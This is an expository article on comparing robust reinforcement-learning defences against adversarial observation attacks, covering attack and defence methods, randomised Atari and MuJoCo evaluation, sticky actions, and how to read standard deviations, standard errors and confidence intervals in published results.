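# Fair comparison of robust reinforcement-learning defences: randomised environments, episode variance and reuse of published baseline checkpoints

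## What is compared when two robust reinforcement-learning defences are ranked?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn rewards in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. Since 2017, several research groups have shown that tiny, deliberate changes to what a trained agent observes can make it fail at a task it had mastered. A robust reinforcement-learning defence is a training method meant to keep the agent's score high under such an attack. Papers that propose defences rank them by average score under attack, mostly on Atari video games and on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each average depends on many choices about training, attacking and testing, which research groups make differently.

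### From state to return

At each time step the environment is in a state s. In Hopper, a MuJoCo task in which a one-legged robot is rewarded for moving forward, the state consists of eleven numbers that describe the robot's posture and motion. The agent receives an observation of the state and picks an action, which in Hopper is the set of forces at the robot's joints. The environment then gives a reward and moves to its next state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π, where π(a|s) is the probability of picking action a on observing s. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

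Most of the defences build on one of two training algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total reward that will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This suits Atari, where the actions are a small set of joystick moves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs the policy directly, and it limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous one. Researchers use PPO for MuJoCo, where actions are continuous quantities. A "vanilla" agent is trained with either algorithm and no defence.

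After training, researchers freeze the agent and run evaluation episodes to score it. They measure its natural return, which is the reward it collects without an attacker, and its attacked return, which is the reward it collects while an attacker alters its observations.

### What the attacker may change

The usual formal setting comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An attacker is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false observation ν(s). The agent chooses its action from ν(s), but the environment moves on from s. A car with a corrupted GPS signal is in this position: the reading is wrong, the car stays where it is, and the next turn of the wheel acts on the real road. The false observation must stay close to the truth:

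ν(s) ∈ B(s), where B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i }

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one component. On Atari, where pixel brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, a common budget is 1/255, or one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. On MuJoCo the budget applies to normalised states, so Hopper's usual budget of 0.075 has no physical unit. The attacker may act at every time step, and in most of the literature it also knows the agent's weights.

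"Robust reinforcement learning" also refers to a neighbouring field in which agents are tested against changes to the environment itself, such as to a robot's mass or the floor's friction. An agent that copes with a heavier body may still fail when its observations are false, so scores from the two fields do not belong in one ranking.

A policy with a high natural return can have a low return under attack, as a toy environment constructed by Zhang and colleagues in 2020 shows. It has three states, with two actions available in each. The best ordinary policy takes the second action in state 1 and the first action in states 2 and 3. It earns one point at every step, for a total of 100 when later rewards are discounted slightly. An attacker then shows the agent state 2 whenever it is in state 1, and state 1 whenever it is in state 2 or 3. Every action is now wrong, and the total falls to zero.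 A policy that ignores its observation and picks either action with equal probability collects 50 with or without the attacker. The first policy therefore ranks 50 points ahead on natural return but 50 points behind under attack. Real benchmarks limit the attacker far more tightly, but a defence still has to change what the agent does, and a gain under attack may come with a lower natural return.

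### Why nobody can read off the worst case

The quantity that a defence is supposed to raise is the return under the most damaging attacker within the budget:

W(π) = min over all ν with ν(s) ∈ B(s) of E[ Σₜ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over any randomness in the start state, the environment's transitions and the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains why this minimum is practically impossible to evaluate. Finding the worst change to even a single observation of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The number of ways an episode can unfold also grows exponentially with its length.

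Mathematical guarantees help on easier tasks. For some agents, a verification program can prove that no change within ε alters the chosen action. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved this for every action one defended agent took in their Pong test episodes, so no attacker with a budget of 1/255 could have lowered its return in those episodes. With the same defence on RoadRunner, a harder Atari game, the proof covered only 47.5 per cent of actions. On MuJoCo, where actions are continuous, the available proofs bound how much an action can change, but nobody has a practical way to turn that bound into a guaranteed return.

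Researchers therefore estimate an upper bound on the minimum. They attack the agent in several ways, average the return under each attack, and report the lowest average, called the worst attacked return. Apart from sampling noise, W(π) is at most this figure. Omitting an attack or tuning one badly can make the agent look more robust than it is.

### The attacks that recur

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack on DQN agents. It alters the image in several small steps, each making the agent's preferred action look less attractive, while keeping the result within the budget. The attack is designed to change the agent's action, but the new action need not be worse. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a stronger PGD attack sometimes raised an agent's return slightly, and took this as a sign that the attack is weak.

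Maximal action difference (MAD, or MaxDiff in some papers) is a similar attack for continuous actions. It searches the allowed observations for the one that changes the policy's output the most. Like PGD, it uses only the current step.

The Robust Sarsa attack takes some account of future reward. The attacker first watches the frozen agent play and trains its own network to estimate how much reward follows each action in each state. The attacker then selects the observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest estimate. "Robust" refers to an extra training term that stops the estimate from jumping when an action changes slightly. This term made the attack much stronger in the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where a vanilla PPO agent on Hopper kept an average return of 2757 against the attack without the term and 779 against the attack with it.

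A stronger approach is to learn the whole attack. Finding the best attacker for a frozen agent is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on this problem without needing access to the agent's internals. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the attack because a trained network is not guaranteed to find the true minimum. Later papers call the attack SA-RL.

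SA-RL has to learn a perturbation for every component of the observation, which becomes very hard when the observation is an image. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack with two parts, in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. A learned "director" decides in which direction to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor", an optimisation routine that involves no learning, computes the change to the observation that shifts that choice furthest in the chosen direction. The director's problem is small because an Atari game has at most 18 actions, compared with many thousands of pixels, but PA-AD needs the agent's weights. PA-AD is usually the stronger of the two learned attacks, but against vanilla PPO on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, SA-RL reduced the average return to −660 and PA-AD only to −356.

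An agent's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. A vanilla PPO agent on Hopper appears in three papers with the same natural return, 3167. In 2020, MAD reduced its return to about 1505, Robust Sarsa to 779, and a combination of the two to 734. SA-RL reduced it to 636 the next year, and PA-AD later reduced it to 160. The spread of the natural return also matches across the papers, which suggests that they all tested the same agent. If so, its true worst case never changed, but the published estimate of it fell by nearly four fifths, from 734 to 160, as attacks improved.

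### The defences that recur

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) sorts the defences into two families. Regularisation methods add a robustness term to the training loss. Attack-driven methods let an attacker disturb the episodes from which the agent learns during training.

SA regularisation, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, is the oldest of the methods that still serve as standard baselines. It penalises the policy for changing its output anywhere inside the budget:

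loss = ordinary loss + κ · max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

D measures the distance between two distributions over actions, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The method is called SA-PPO when applied to PPO. SA-DQN uses a related penalty that keeps the agent's top-rated action ranked first. The justification is a theorem that the return an agent can lose to the best attacker is at most a constant times the largest such distance between action distributions. The inner maximum is hard to compute, so SA-PPO comes in two versions. One searches for it by noisy gradient steps (SGLD), and the other calculates an upper bound on it (convex relaxation).

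RADIAL, Oikarinen and colleagues' method, also calculates bounds on the network's output under any allowed perturbation, but with a technique that needs less computation. For DQN, it penalises overlap between the range of the chosen action's value and the ranges of clearly worse actions, but tolerates overlap between actions that are about equally good. For PPO, it minimises an upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack.

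ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) is a defence that Zhang and colleagues built on SA-RL in 2021. Training alternates between improving an attacker against the current agent and improving the agent against the current attacker. Their strongest version gives the agent a memory of past observations and adds SA regularisation. PA-ATLA, by Sun and colleagues, keeps the alternation but uses PA-AD as the attacker.

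*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL. The method trains an additional network, on experience already collected by ordinary training, to estimate the lowest return that any attacker within the budget could force. It then steers the policy towards actions with high estimates. It also applies an SA-style penalty, with more weight on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

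The methods are based on different views of where an agent's weakness lies. SA regularisation and RADIAL mainly address the neural network, whose output changes too much when its input changes slightly. Liang and colleagues object that an agent with a steady network can still follow a dangerous policy. In their example, one of two routes home passes right beside a bomb. A slight error on that route can be fatal, however smooth the agent's network, while an agent on the other route can survive several. ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL all try to teach the safer route, but ATLA and PA-ATLA need extra computation to train a second learner. The difference also matters for testing, because an attack that treats each step separately mostly tests the network's smoothness. An agent can withstand such an attack and still be vulnerable to an attacker that plans ahead.

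### A claim about an agent and a claim about a method

A table of returns under attack may show that one agent is more robust than another, or that one method produces more robust agents than another. Abstracts nearly always make the claim about methods, although the reported returns often come from single agents.

Write S(π) for the worst attacked return of a frozen agent π. The claim about agents is then S(π₁) > S(π₂), and enough evaluation episodes under strong enough attacks can settle it. A method, however, does not produce one fixed agent. Its training run starts from a random seed k, which determines the network's initial weights, the actions it happens to explore and so the data it learns from. Call the resulting agent M(k). S(M(k)) takes a different value for each k, and a claim about methods A and B compares two whole collections of values, for instance through their medians:

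median over k of S(A(k)) > median over k of S(B(k))

Fifty more evaluation episodes make the estimate of S(π) more precise for one trained agent, but only more training runs can show how the score varies with the training seed.

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2020, when Zhang and colleagues warned that PPO can vary widely from run to run. They trained vanilla PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times each and plotted the spread beside a table of results for single agents. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the median agent. Even a single training run can yield very different agents, depending on when the agent is saved. In one run of ATLA on Hopper, the average return under the Robust Sarsa attack was 3181 after 80 per cent of training and 2244 at the end.

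An engineer about to install a particular saved network in a robot needs the claim about that network, and the merits of its training method don't matter. Someone choosing a method for a new task has no trained agent yet, so they can rely only on the claim about methods.

### One row of a table

The 2020 results of Zhang and colleagues for vanilla PPO on Hopper, with ε = 0.075, fill one row of their table and show how much a single row takes for granted. Turned on its side, the row reads:

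| Attack | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 3167.6 ± 541.6 |
| Random | 2915.2 ± 677.7 |
| Critic | 1799.0 ± 935.2 |
| MAD | 1505.2 ± 382.0 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779.4 ± 33.2 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 733.8 ± 44.6 |

The critic attack uses a value network from the agent's training, while the random attack only adds noise. The strongest attack reduces vanilla PPO's return by 77 per cent from its natural level, to 733.8. The worst attacked return in the same table is 1224.2 for SA-PPO with convex relaxation and 1403.3 for SA-PPO with SGLD, so both versions of the defence rank above vanilla PPO. Vanilla PPO's figure, and therefore the size of the defence's lead, depends on all of the following.

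- The environment's version. MuJoCo tasks exist in numbered versions, and Zhang and colleagues write "Hopper-v2" only in their settings for a different training algorithm, DDPG. An example command in the recent software library of Andam and colleagues runs version 5 of HalfCheetah.
- The start states. Each episode begins from a randomly drawn position, and a different draw gives the same frozen agent a different return. Whether a test should add further randomness is an open choice.
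- The number of episodes, here 50.
- How the agent acts during the test. A PPO policy is a probability distribution, and a tester can sample from it or always take its central value. Sun and colleagues specify the central value for their MuJoCo tests.
- The scale of the budget. Since ε applies to normalised states, 0.075 means the same physical disturbance for two agents only if both normalise their observations in the same way.
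- The training behind the agent. Vanilla PPO ran for two million steps with settings that an earlier study had tuned for it. SA-PPO used the same settings without further tuning, plus a penalty weight chosen from six candidates.
- Which agent the row describes. It is one agent. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues report the median agent of 11 training runs, but they attach no such rule to the PPO table.
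- The attacks. There were five, and Robust Sarsa has settings of its own, from which the reported score takes the most damaging. Learned attackers need still more tuning, and Andam and colleagues found that the settings that work best against one agent often fail against another.
- The meaning of "±". Here it is the standard deviation, the spread of the 50 individual returns. Oikarinen and colleagues print the standard error, the uncertainty of the average, which is several times smaller for the same data.
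- Where the baseline came from. Zhang and colleagues trained this agent themselves and released their trained agents. A later group that wants vanilla PPO or SA-PPO in its own table can copy the printed score, download the checkpoint (the saved file of the agent's weights) and attack it afresh, or train the method again from scratch.

Copying a baseline's published score keeps all the choices behind it, including those that the new paper makes differently for its own method. Downloading the published checkpoint allows up-to-date attacks and tests, but a single agent still represents the method. Retraining can supply many agents, but the new group may train the rival method less well than its inventors did. These approaches can produce different scores for the same defence, and a shared library or benchmark removes only the differences that its code standardises.

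## Why should the test environment be randomised?

An average over 50 evaluation episodes is more informative than a single episode only if the episodes differ. If a frozen agent plays a deterministic game against a deterministic attack, all 50 episodes are the same, and their average describes how the agent handles one sequence of events. A test therefore needs randomness. Benchmarks differ in where that randomness comes from and how much of the episode it affects.

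### Where chance enters an episode

In MuJoCo tasks, most of the randomness comes from the robot's starting state. OpenAI Gym, which many researchers use to run these tasks, adds a little random noise to that state in each episode. The simulated physics is then deterministic.

Atari games usually lack even that. The original console had no source of random numbers, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. In almost every game, the same joystick moves lead to the same outcome every time. Researchers add chance from outside, most often in one of two ways. The first is to make the agent idle for a random number of steps at the start, commonly up to 30. These idle steps are called no-ops. The second is "sticky actions", which Machado and colleagues proposed as a standard. At every step, the emulator may ignore the agent's new choice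 and repeat the previous action:

executed action = the agent's new choice, with probability 1 − ς; the previous action, with probability ς

They set ς to 0.25, so the agent's new choice fails to take effect immediately a quarter of the time.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. A random seed determines each level and can change its layout, its appearance and where things start.

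The agent also adds randomness if the tester samples actions from its policy. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this in their main tests by always taking the most probable action. Some defences add their own noise. For example, the defence in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds fresh random noise to every observation before the agent acts on it, during both training and testing.

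Finally, the attack may involve randomness. PGD can start its search from a random point within the budget, and MAD searches with noisy gradient steps. Two runs of the same attack on the same agent can therefore produce different returns even if the game is deterministic.

### An agent that ignores its observations

Suppose an agent has memorised a winning sequence of moves and plays it whatever appears on the screen. An attacker who alters the screen, or even blanks it, cannot change what the agent does. The agent's attacked return therefore equals its natural return for every attacker ν and every budget ε, so it gets a perfect robustness score.

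The coin-flipping policy in Zhang and colleagues' toy environment was immune for the same reason, but it lost half of its natural return. In a deterministic game, an agent that memorises actions may be immune without losing any return. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues used versions of Pong and Freeway with sticky actions. They write that without sticky actions, the robustness problem "could be trivially solved by memorizing a winning sequence of actions".

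Memorisation can work surprisingly well on Atari. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which keeps a tree of every history it has tried and mostly follows the best one so far, with occasional random moves to look for a better one. They compared it with DQN after 50 million frames, first in the deterministic games and then with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
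|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6909 | 308 | 3501 | 3123 |
| Beam Rider | 1132 | 428 | 4687 | 4552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1397 | 1431 |
| Space Invaders | 1432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Sticky actions cut its Asterix score by 96 per cent and DQN's by 11 per cent. The Brute did badly on Freeway in both settings, so a good action sequence can be hard to find even in a deterministic game. The DQN scores come from the last 100 episodes of learning, so each agent had trained under the conditions in which it was scored. A frozen agent trained without sticky actions could lose more when tested with them.

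None of the standard defences resembles the Brute, but their training may still push agents towards similar behaviour. A policy that ignores the observation incurs no SA penalty, because perturbing the observation does not change its output. Only the ordinary part of the loss, which rewards good play, encourages the agent to use the observation, and this effect is weaker in games where the observation matters less. An ordinary DQN agent has no clock, so it cannot follow a long sequence of actions by counting steps, but it could come to rely on a few coarse cues or, in a simple game, press the same button most of the time. This argument is based on the form of the loss, not on experiments.

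No-ops are a weak remedy because they change only where the episode starts. The game is deterministic from then on, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. They found that no-ops have no effect on Freeway, a game that robustness papers often use. Sticky actions keep the game unpredictable throughout the episode. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones would also do this, but it can ruin good play in a game such as Q\*bert, where one wrong hop sends the character off a pyramid.

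Sticky actions typically lower scores, but they need not change a ranking. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, reports that Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, scored higher than DQN both with and without sticky actions. Using sticky actions may matter little for ordinary agents, but it matters for agents that have learned to exploit determinism, and a deterministic test cannot identify those agents.

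Software defaults for sticky actions still differ. Dopamine turns them on. The Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, applies up to 30 no-ops but leaves sticky actions off by default (*Atari Wrappers*). In OpenAI Gym, the setting can depend on one character in the game's name. The "NoFrameskip-v0" versions, which Kumar and colleagues used, have sticky actions, while the "NoFrameskip-v4" versions do not. A researcher who accepts the Stable-Baselines3 defaults and tests on Freeway may therefore have almost no randomness in the environment.

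### Scores with zero spread

Some published scores have a standard deviation of zero, so every episode must have ended with the same score. In an early version of their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues report that SA-DQN with convex relaxation scored 21.0 ± 0.0 on Pong and 30.0 ± 0.0 on Freeway over 50 episodes. It got these scores without an attack, under a 10-step PGD attack and under a 50-step one.

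On Pong, a score ceiling explains the zero variance. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a score of 21 means that the agent won 21–0. The rallies could differ between games without changing that score, as long as the agent won every point. Vanilla DQN also scored 21.0 ± 0.0 without an attack, and −21.0 ± 0.0 with one, the lowest possible score.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point for each crossing before time runs out. SA-DQN scored exactly 30 in each of its 50 episodes. This is harder to explain because 30 is not the maximum score, as vanilla DQN averaged 34.0 ± 0.2 in the same table. The identical scores suggest that SA-DQN's episodes were nearly identical. They may still have differed slightly, since vanilla DQN's small spread shows that there was some chance in its own episodes. SA-DQN may have learned a routine that small differences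 did not disturb.

The kind of proof that Zhang and colleagues obtained for Pong also holds for every action this agent takes in the Freeway test. This explains why the agent scores the same with and without an attack, but such a proof would also hold for a network that ignored the screen.

Later results rule out the most extreme explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested an SA-DQN agent with the same natural score on Freeway, using larger budgets and 20 episodes. The agent averaged 30.05 at 3/255, which is what nineteen scores of 30 and one of 31 would give. Its average fell to 27.65 at 5/255, so its actions did depend on what it saw. It remains unclear whether the agent's 20 episodes at the smallest budget were 20 separate tests or one test repeated 20 times.

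Anyone can investigate, because the authors' code page, *SA DQN*, offers the trained models for download. Four checks would help:

- Record the agent's actions and compare them between episodes. If the sequences match, 50 episodes contain no more information than one.
- Replay the actions from one episode in new episodes without showing the agent anything. If the replay also scores about 30, the test cannot tell a watchful agent from a memorising one.
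- Score an agent that presses the same button throughout. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the original paper on the Atari benchmark, included such agents among its baselines. Freeway is an obvious candidate, since most of the game consists of walking up.
- Turn on sticky actions and test the agent again. A collapse would point to memorisation, though a modest drop could simply mean that the agent had never trained with them.

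### How much one agent's scores can vary

It is unusual for an agent's scores to have zero spread across episodes. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured how widely the scores of individual Atari agents vary when nobody attacks them. They trained ten agents for each combination of three standard algorithms and five games, then froze each agent and had it play 100 episodes. They did not use sticky actions, so the agents' own sampling of actions probably caused much of the variation.

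The averages were poor summaries. PPO agents on Breakout had a mean score of 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, but individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. On Q\*bert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm averaged 2425.4, with a standard error of 53.8. Their scores fell into two clusters, and the average lay in the gap between them. The other two algorithms did not produce this pattern on Q\*bert, so the game was probably not the cause.

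All ten agents in one set had similar score distributions. A researcher who saw each agent play only a few games might have concluded that some training runs had gone better than others, when the scores were really varying from game to game. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores. This takes little extra work, because the already trained agents only have to play more games.

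On MuJoCo, a little noise in the start state can expose failures. In the early version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, over 100 episodes in each of four tasks, without attacking them. The agents had high median returns but occasionally failed badly. A DDPG policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so the likely cause is the small random change to the start state.

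Agents trained with the defence SA-DDPG had much better worst episodes. Their natural returns also varied less in a separate 50-episode test on Hopper, where vanilla DDPG scored 3180 ± 390 and SA-DDPG with convex relaxation scored 3496 ± 31. The averages differ by about 300 points, but they don't show the difference in reliability, which an engineer might care about more. Under attack, an average of 1500 could likewise come from an agent that always earns about 1500, or from one that earns 3000 half the time and nothing otherwise.

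Detecting rare failures also takes more episodes than many tests include. If an agent fails in 2 per cent of episodes, there is a 67 per cent chance that a 20-episode test will show no failures. The chance falls to 36 per cent with 50 episodes and 13 per cent with 100. These figures assume that the episodes are independent. In a nearly deterministic game they are not, so running more episodes hardly helps.

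Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, provide an example of recent practice. Their benchmark covers a lunar-landing task and a highway-driving task, and uses 40 episodes for each of three seeds at each budget. The defences are filters applied to the observation before it reaches an ordinary agent, so the scores do not bear directly on SA-DQN or RADIAL. The handling of chance would suit those defences equally well. A formula computes each episode's seed from the experiment's seed s and the episode's number ℓ:

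episode seed = (10007 · s + ℓ) mod 2³¹

The formula does not include the defence or the attack, so every defence gets the same list of random starts and none can score higher by drawing easier ones. The episodes may diverge after that, because different agents take different actions.

### New starts, new levels and changed physics

"Randomised environment" can refer to different tests. Adding noise to the start state keeps the training task the same and tests whether the agent can do it from slightly different positions. A new level may contain a layout that the agent has never seen, so a good result with new starts does not imply a good result on new levels. Changing the physics is a third kind of test, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an environment's dynamics from attacks on observations.

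Even the proof for Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent covers only the start conditions they tested. They noted that a guarantee for every start condition would be much harder to obtain.

Oikarinen and colleagues combined observation attacks with new levels in what they believed was the first robustness test of agents trained on ProcGen. They followed the benchmark's usual protocol for easy mode, which *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also describes. An agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on levels drawn from the full range the game can generate. They trained vanilla PPO and RADIAL-PPO on three games and scored each agent over 1,000 episodes on the training levels and 1,000 on the full range. The table gives average returns without an attack and under PGD with a budget of 5/255.

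| Game | Agent | Training levels, no attack | Full range, no attack | Training levels, attacked | Full range, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | PPO | 30.20 | 26.09 | 8.79 | 8.51 |
| Fruitbot | RADIAL-PPO | 28.03 | 26.08 | 27.50 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun | PPO | 8.31 | 6.65 | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun | RADIAL-PPO | 7.12 | 6.66 | 7.34 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.69 | 4.22 | 3.42 | 3.15 |
| Jumper | RADIAL-PPO | 6.59 | 3.85 | 6.83 | 3.59 |

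The choice of test levels changes how much the defence appears to reduce natural return. On the 200 training levels, RADIAL-PPO has a lower natural return than vanilla PPO in all three games. On the full range of levels, the two have about the same return in Fruitbot and CoinRun, so vanilla PPO's advantage in those games was specific to the levels it was trained on. Testing only on those levels would have overstated the loss in return for an agent that has to play on others.

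Under attack, RADIAL-PPO keeps nearly all of its return on Fruitbot and CoinRun, on both familiar and new levels. On Jumper, the attack does it no measurable harm on the training levels, but its natural return falls by more than 40 per cent when it is tested on the full range of levels. Its lead over vanilla PPO under attack also shrinks, from 3.41 points on the training levels to 0.44 on the full range. At the smaller budget of 1/255, the two agents score almost the same on the full range, at 3.93 and 3.90. The defence preserves the agent's existing ability, but neither agent plays unfamiliar Jumper levels well.

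The test covers only three of ProcGen's 16 games and does not compare the method with any rival defence. The attack was ordinary PGD, so the returns under attack may be well above the true worst case.

### When one defence has trained for the test

Randomising the test can itself make the comparison unfair if only one of the defences was trained with the same randomness. Suppose defence A trains with sticky actions at ς = 0.25, defence B trains in the deterministic game, and the test uses ς = 0.25. Agent A has already learned to cope with moves that fail to register, while agent B first encounters them in the test. A may then score higher under attack even if it is no better than B at handling false observations.

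An older experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, shows that this kind of familiarity can reverse a ranking. Across 61 Atari games, it compared an agent trained in the deterministic games, which it could memorise, with a version trained with some random disturbance. The first agent did better when the test games were deterministic, but worse when they included mild randomness, whether from no-ops, random moves or repeated actions.

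Training with randomness may be a good way to make an agent robust, and a defence that includes it deserves credit for the result, but it is hard to know which part of the defence produced that result. Researchers who attribute the gain to a new loss function need to train the rival method with the same randomness, or their own method without it. ProcGen's protocol applies this principle by giving every method the same number of training levels. A defence trained on 2,000 levels would probably do better on new ones than a rival trained on 200, regardless of how either method handled attacks.

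Published checkpoints make the problem harder to avoid, because their training conditions are already fixed. If a new paper tests with sticky actions, an older agent downloaded as the baseline may have been trained without them, which could put it at a disadvantage. Testing both agents with and without sticky actions would at least show how much of the new agent's lead depends on them. Testing both at a level of stickiness that neither was trained on, such as ς = 0.4, would show whether the lead holds outside their training conditions.

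## What does the number after "±" say about a score?

An average return under attack usually comes with a second number, as in 2468.4 ± 1205. Zhang and colleagues reported this score in 2020 for an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, after 50 episodes under their most damaging attack. The 1205 is the standard deviation. Some later papers print the standard error instead, which would be ± 170 for the same 50 episodes. A 95 per cent confidence interval would be ± 342.

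### Spread and uncertainty

Suppose a frozen agent plays m episodes, with returns x₁ to xₘ and an average of x̄. The standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (m − 1) ]

The standard deviation, s, describes how far the return of a single episode typically lies from the average. Running more episodes gives a better estimate of s but does not push it towards zero, because the agent's returns vary from one episode to the next.

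The standard error describes the uncertainty of the average:

standard error = s / √m

The standard error is about how far the average score would typically lie from the agent's true average if researchers repeated the test with m new episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves it. For the Walker2d agent, it is 1205 / √50, or about 170.

A confidence interval extends from the average by a multiple of the standard error in each direction. The multiplier depends on the number of results. For a 95 per cent interval, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, gives 4.303 for three results, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand. For 50 episodes it is about 2.01, so the Walker2d agent's interval runs from 2126 to 2811. The "95 per cent" refers to the procedure. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge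 of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that if researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value.

These formulas assume independent episodes, so the SA-DQN agent's standard error of zero on Freeway is little evidence of a precise score if its episodes were nearly identical.

Before comparing scores from different papers, a reader has to check whether the number after "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error. Zhang and colleagues report the standard deviation. Oikarinen and colleagues report the standard error, over 20 episodes on Atari, 50 on MuJoCo and 1,000 on ProcGen. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports the standard error for its Atari results, over 50 episodes. Its defence, CAR-DQN, trains the network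 to keep its largest errors small within the perturbation budget.

Multiplying a standard error by √m recovers the standard deviation. Oikarinen and colleagues report a natural return of 45,870 ± 1380 for SA-DQN on RoadRunner, which implies a standard deviation of 1380 × √20, or about 6200. All three groups also tested SA-DQN, in its convex relaxation version, on RoadRunner under PGD with a budget of 1/255:

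| Source | Printed score | Episodes | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 44,732 ± 8059.5 | 50 | 8060 | 1140 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 44,300 ± 1753 | 20 | 7840 | 1753 |
| Li and colleagues | 44,960 ± 1152 | 50 | 8146 | 1152 |

The groups found almost the same spread, although Li and colleagues trained their own SA-DQN agent. A reader who skipped the captions might think the defence became seven times steadier between 2020 and 2024.

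Sometimes the number after "±" describes variation across training runs instead of episodes, which matters for claims about methods. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) gives the sample standard deviation across three training seeds, using the formula above. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which presents a system that uses a language model to evolve learning algorithms, gives the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of results instead of by one less than that number. The choice of formula matters when there are only three results. For example, *RLDISCOVER* lists PPO returns of 3575.1, 3444.4 and 3556.9 on Hopper, whose standard deviation is 58 by the population formula and 71 by the sample formula.

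### Does the bold number mark a better agent?

Oikarinen and colleagues print the best score for each test in bold. On RoadRunner at 1/255, the bold score belongs to RADIAL-DQN, with 44,445 ± 1148, while SA-DQN has 44,300 ± 1753. The gap is 145 points. If the two sets of episodes are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(1148² + 1753²) ≈ 2100

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap therefore runs from about −4100 to +4400, so these results do not show which agent is better, or that the two are equally good. A lead of several thousand points for either agent would fit the data. Reducing the standard error to half the observed gap of 145 points would take about 17,000 episodes per agent, which is hardly worthwhile for a difference of only 0.3 per cent of the score.

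The same table shows a clear difference between the agents at larger attack budgets. At 3/255, RADIAL-DQN averages 39,560 ± 1621 and SA-DQN 20,170 ± 1822, a gap of 19,390 points, which is about eight times its standard error. RADIAL-DQN's lead on RoadRunner is therefore well supported for these two agents under stronger PGD attacks, but not at 1/255, the budget both defences used in training.

Oikarinen and colleagues also underline any score within one standard error of the best. This helps, but the margin is too narrow for identifying ties. If two agents have the same true average and equal standard errors, their measured averages will differ by more than one standard error in about 48 per cent of comparisons. A 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero only when the gap is more than about 2.8 times the standard error of either score.

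Checking whether two "±" ranges overlap can also mislead. In the 2020 results on Walker2d, the two versions of SA-PPO score 2468.4 ± 1205 and 2076.1 ± 666.7 under the same attack. These ranges are standard deviations and overlap almost completely, but the gap of 392 between the scores has a standard error of 195, which gives an interval from about 4 to 780. This is weak evidence for the first agent, particularly since a table with dozens of such pairs will contain a few gaps of this size by chance. Even confidence intervals can overlap when the difference is fairly clear. Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference.

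### When episodes either fail or finish

An average and a standard deviation describe returns well if most returns lie near the average, but returns under attack often do not. In Hopper and Walker2d, the agent earns rewards at each step and the episode ends when the robot falls, so returns are low when it falls early and high when it stays upright.

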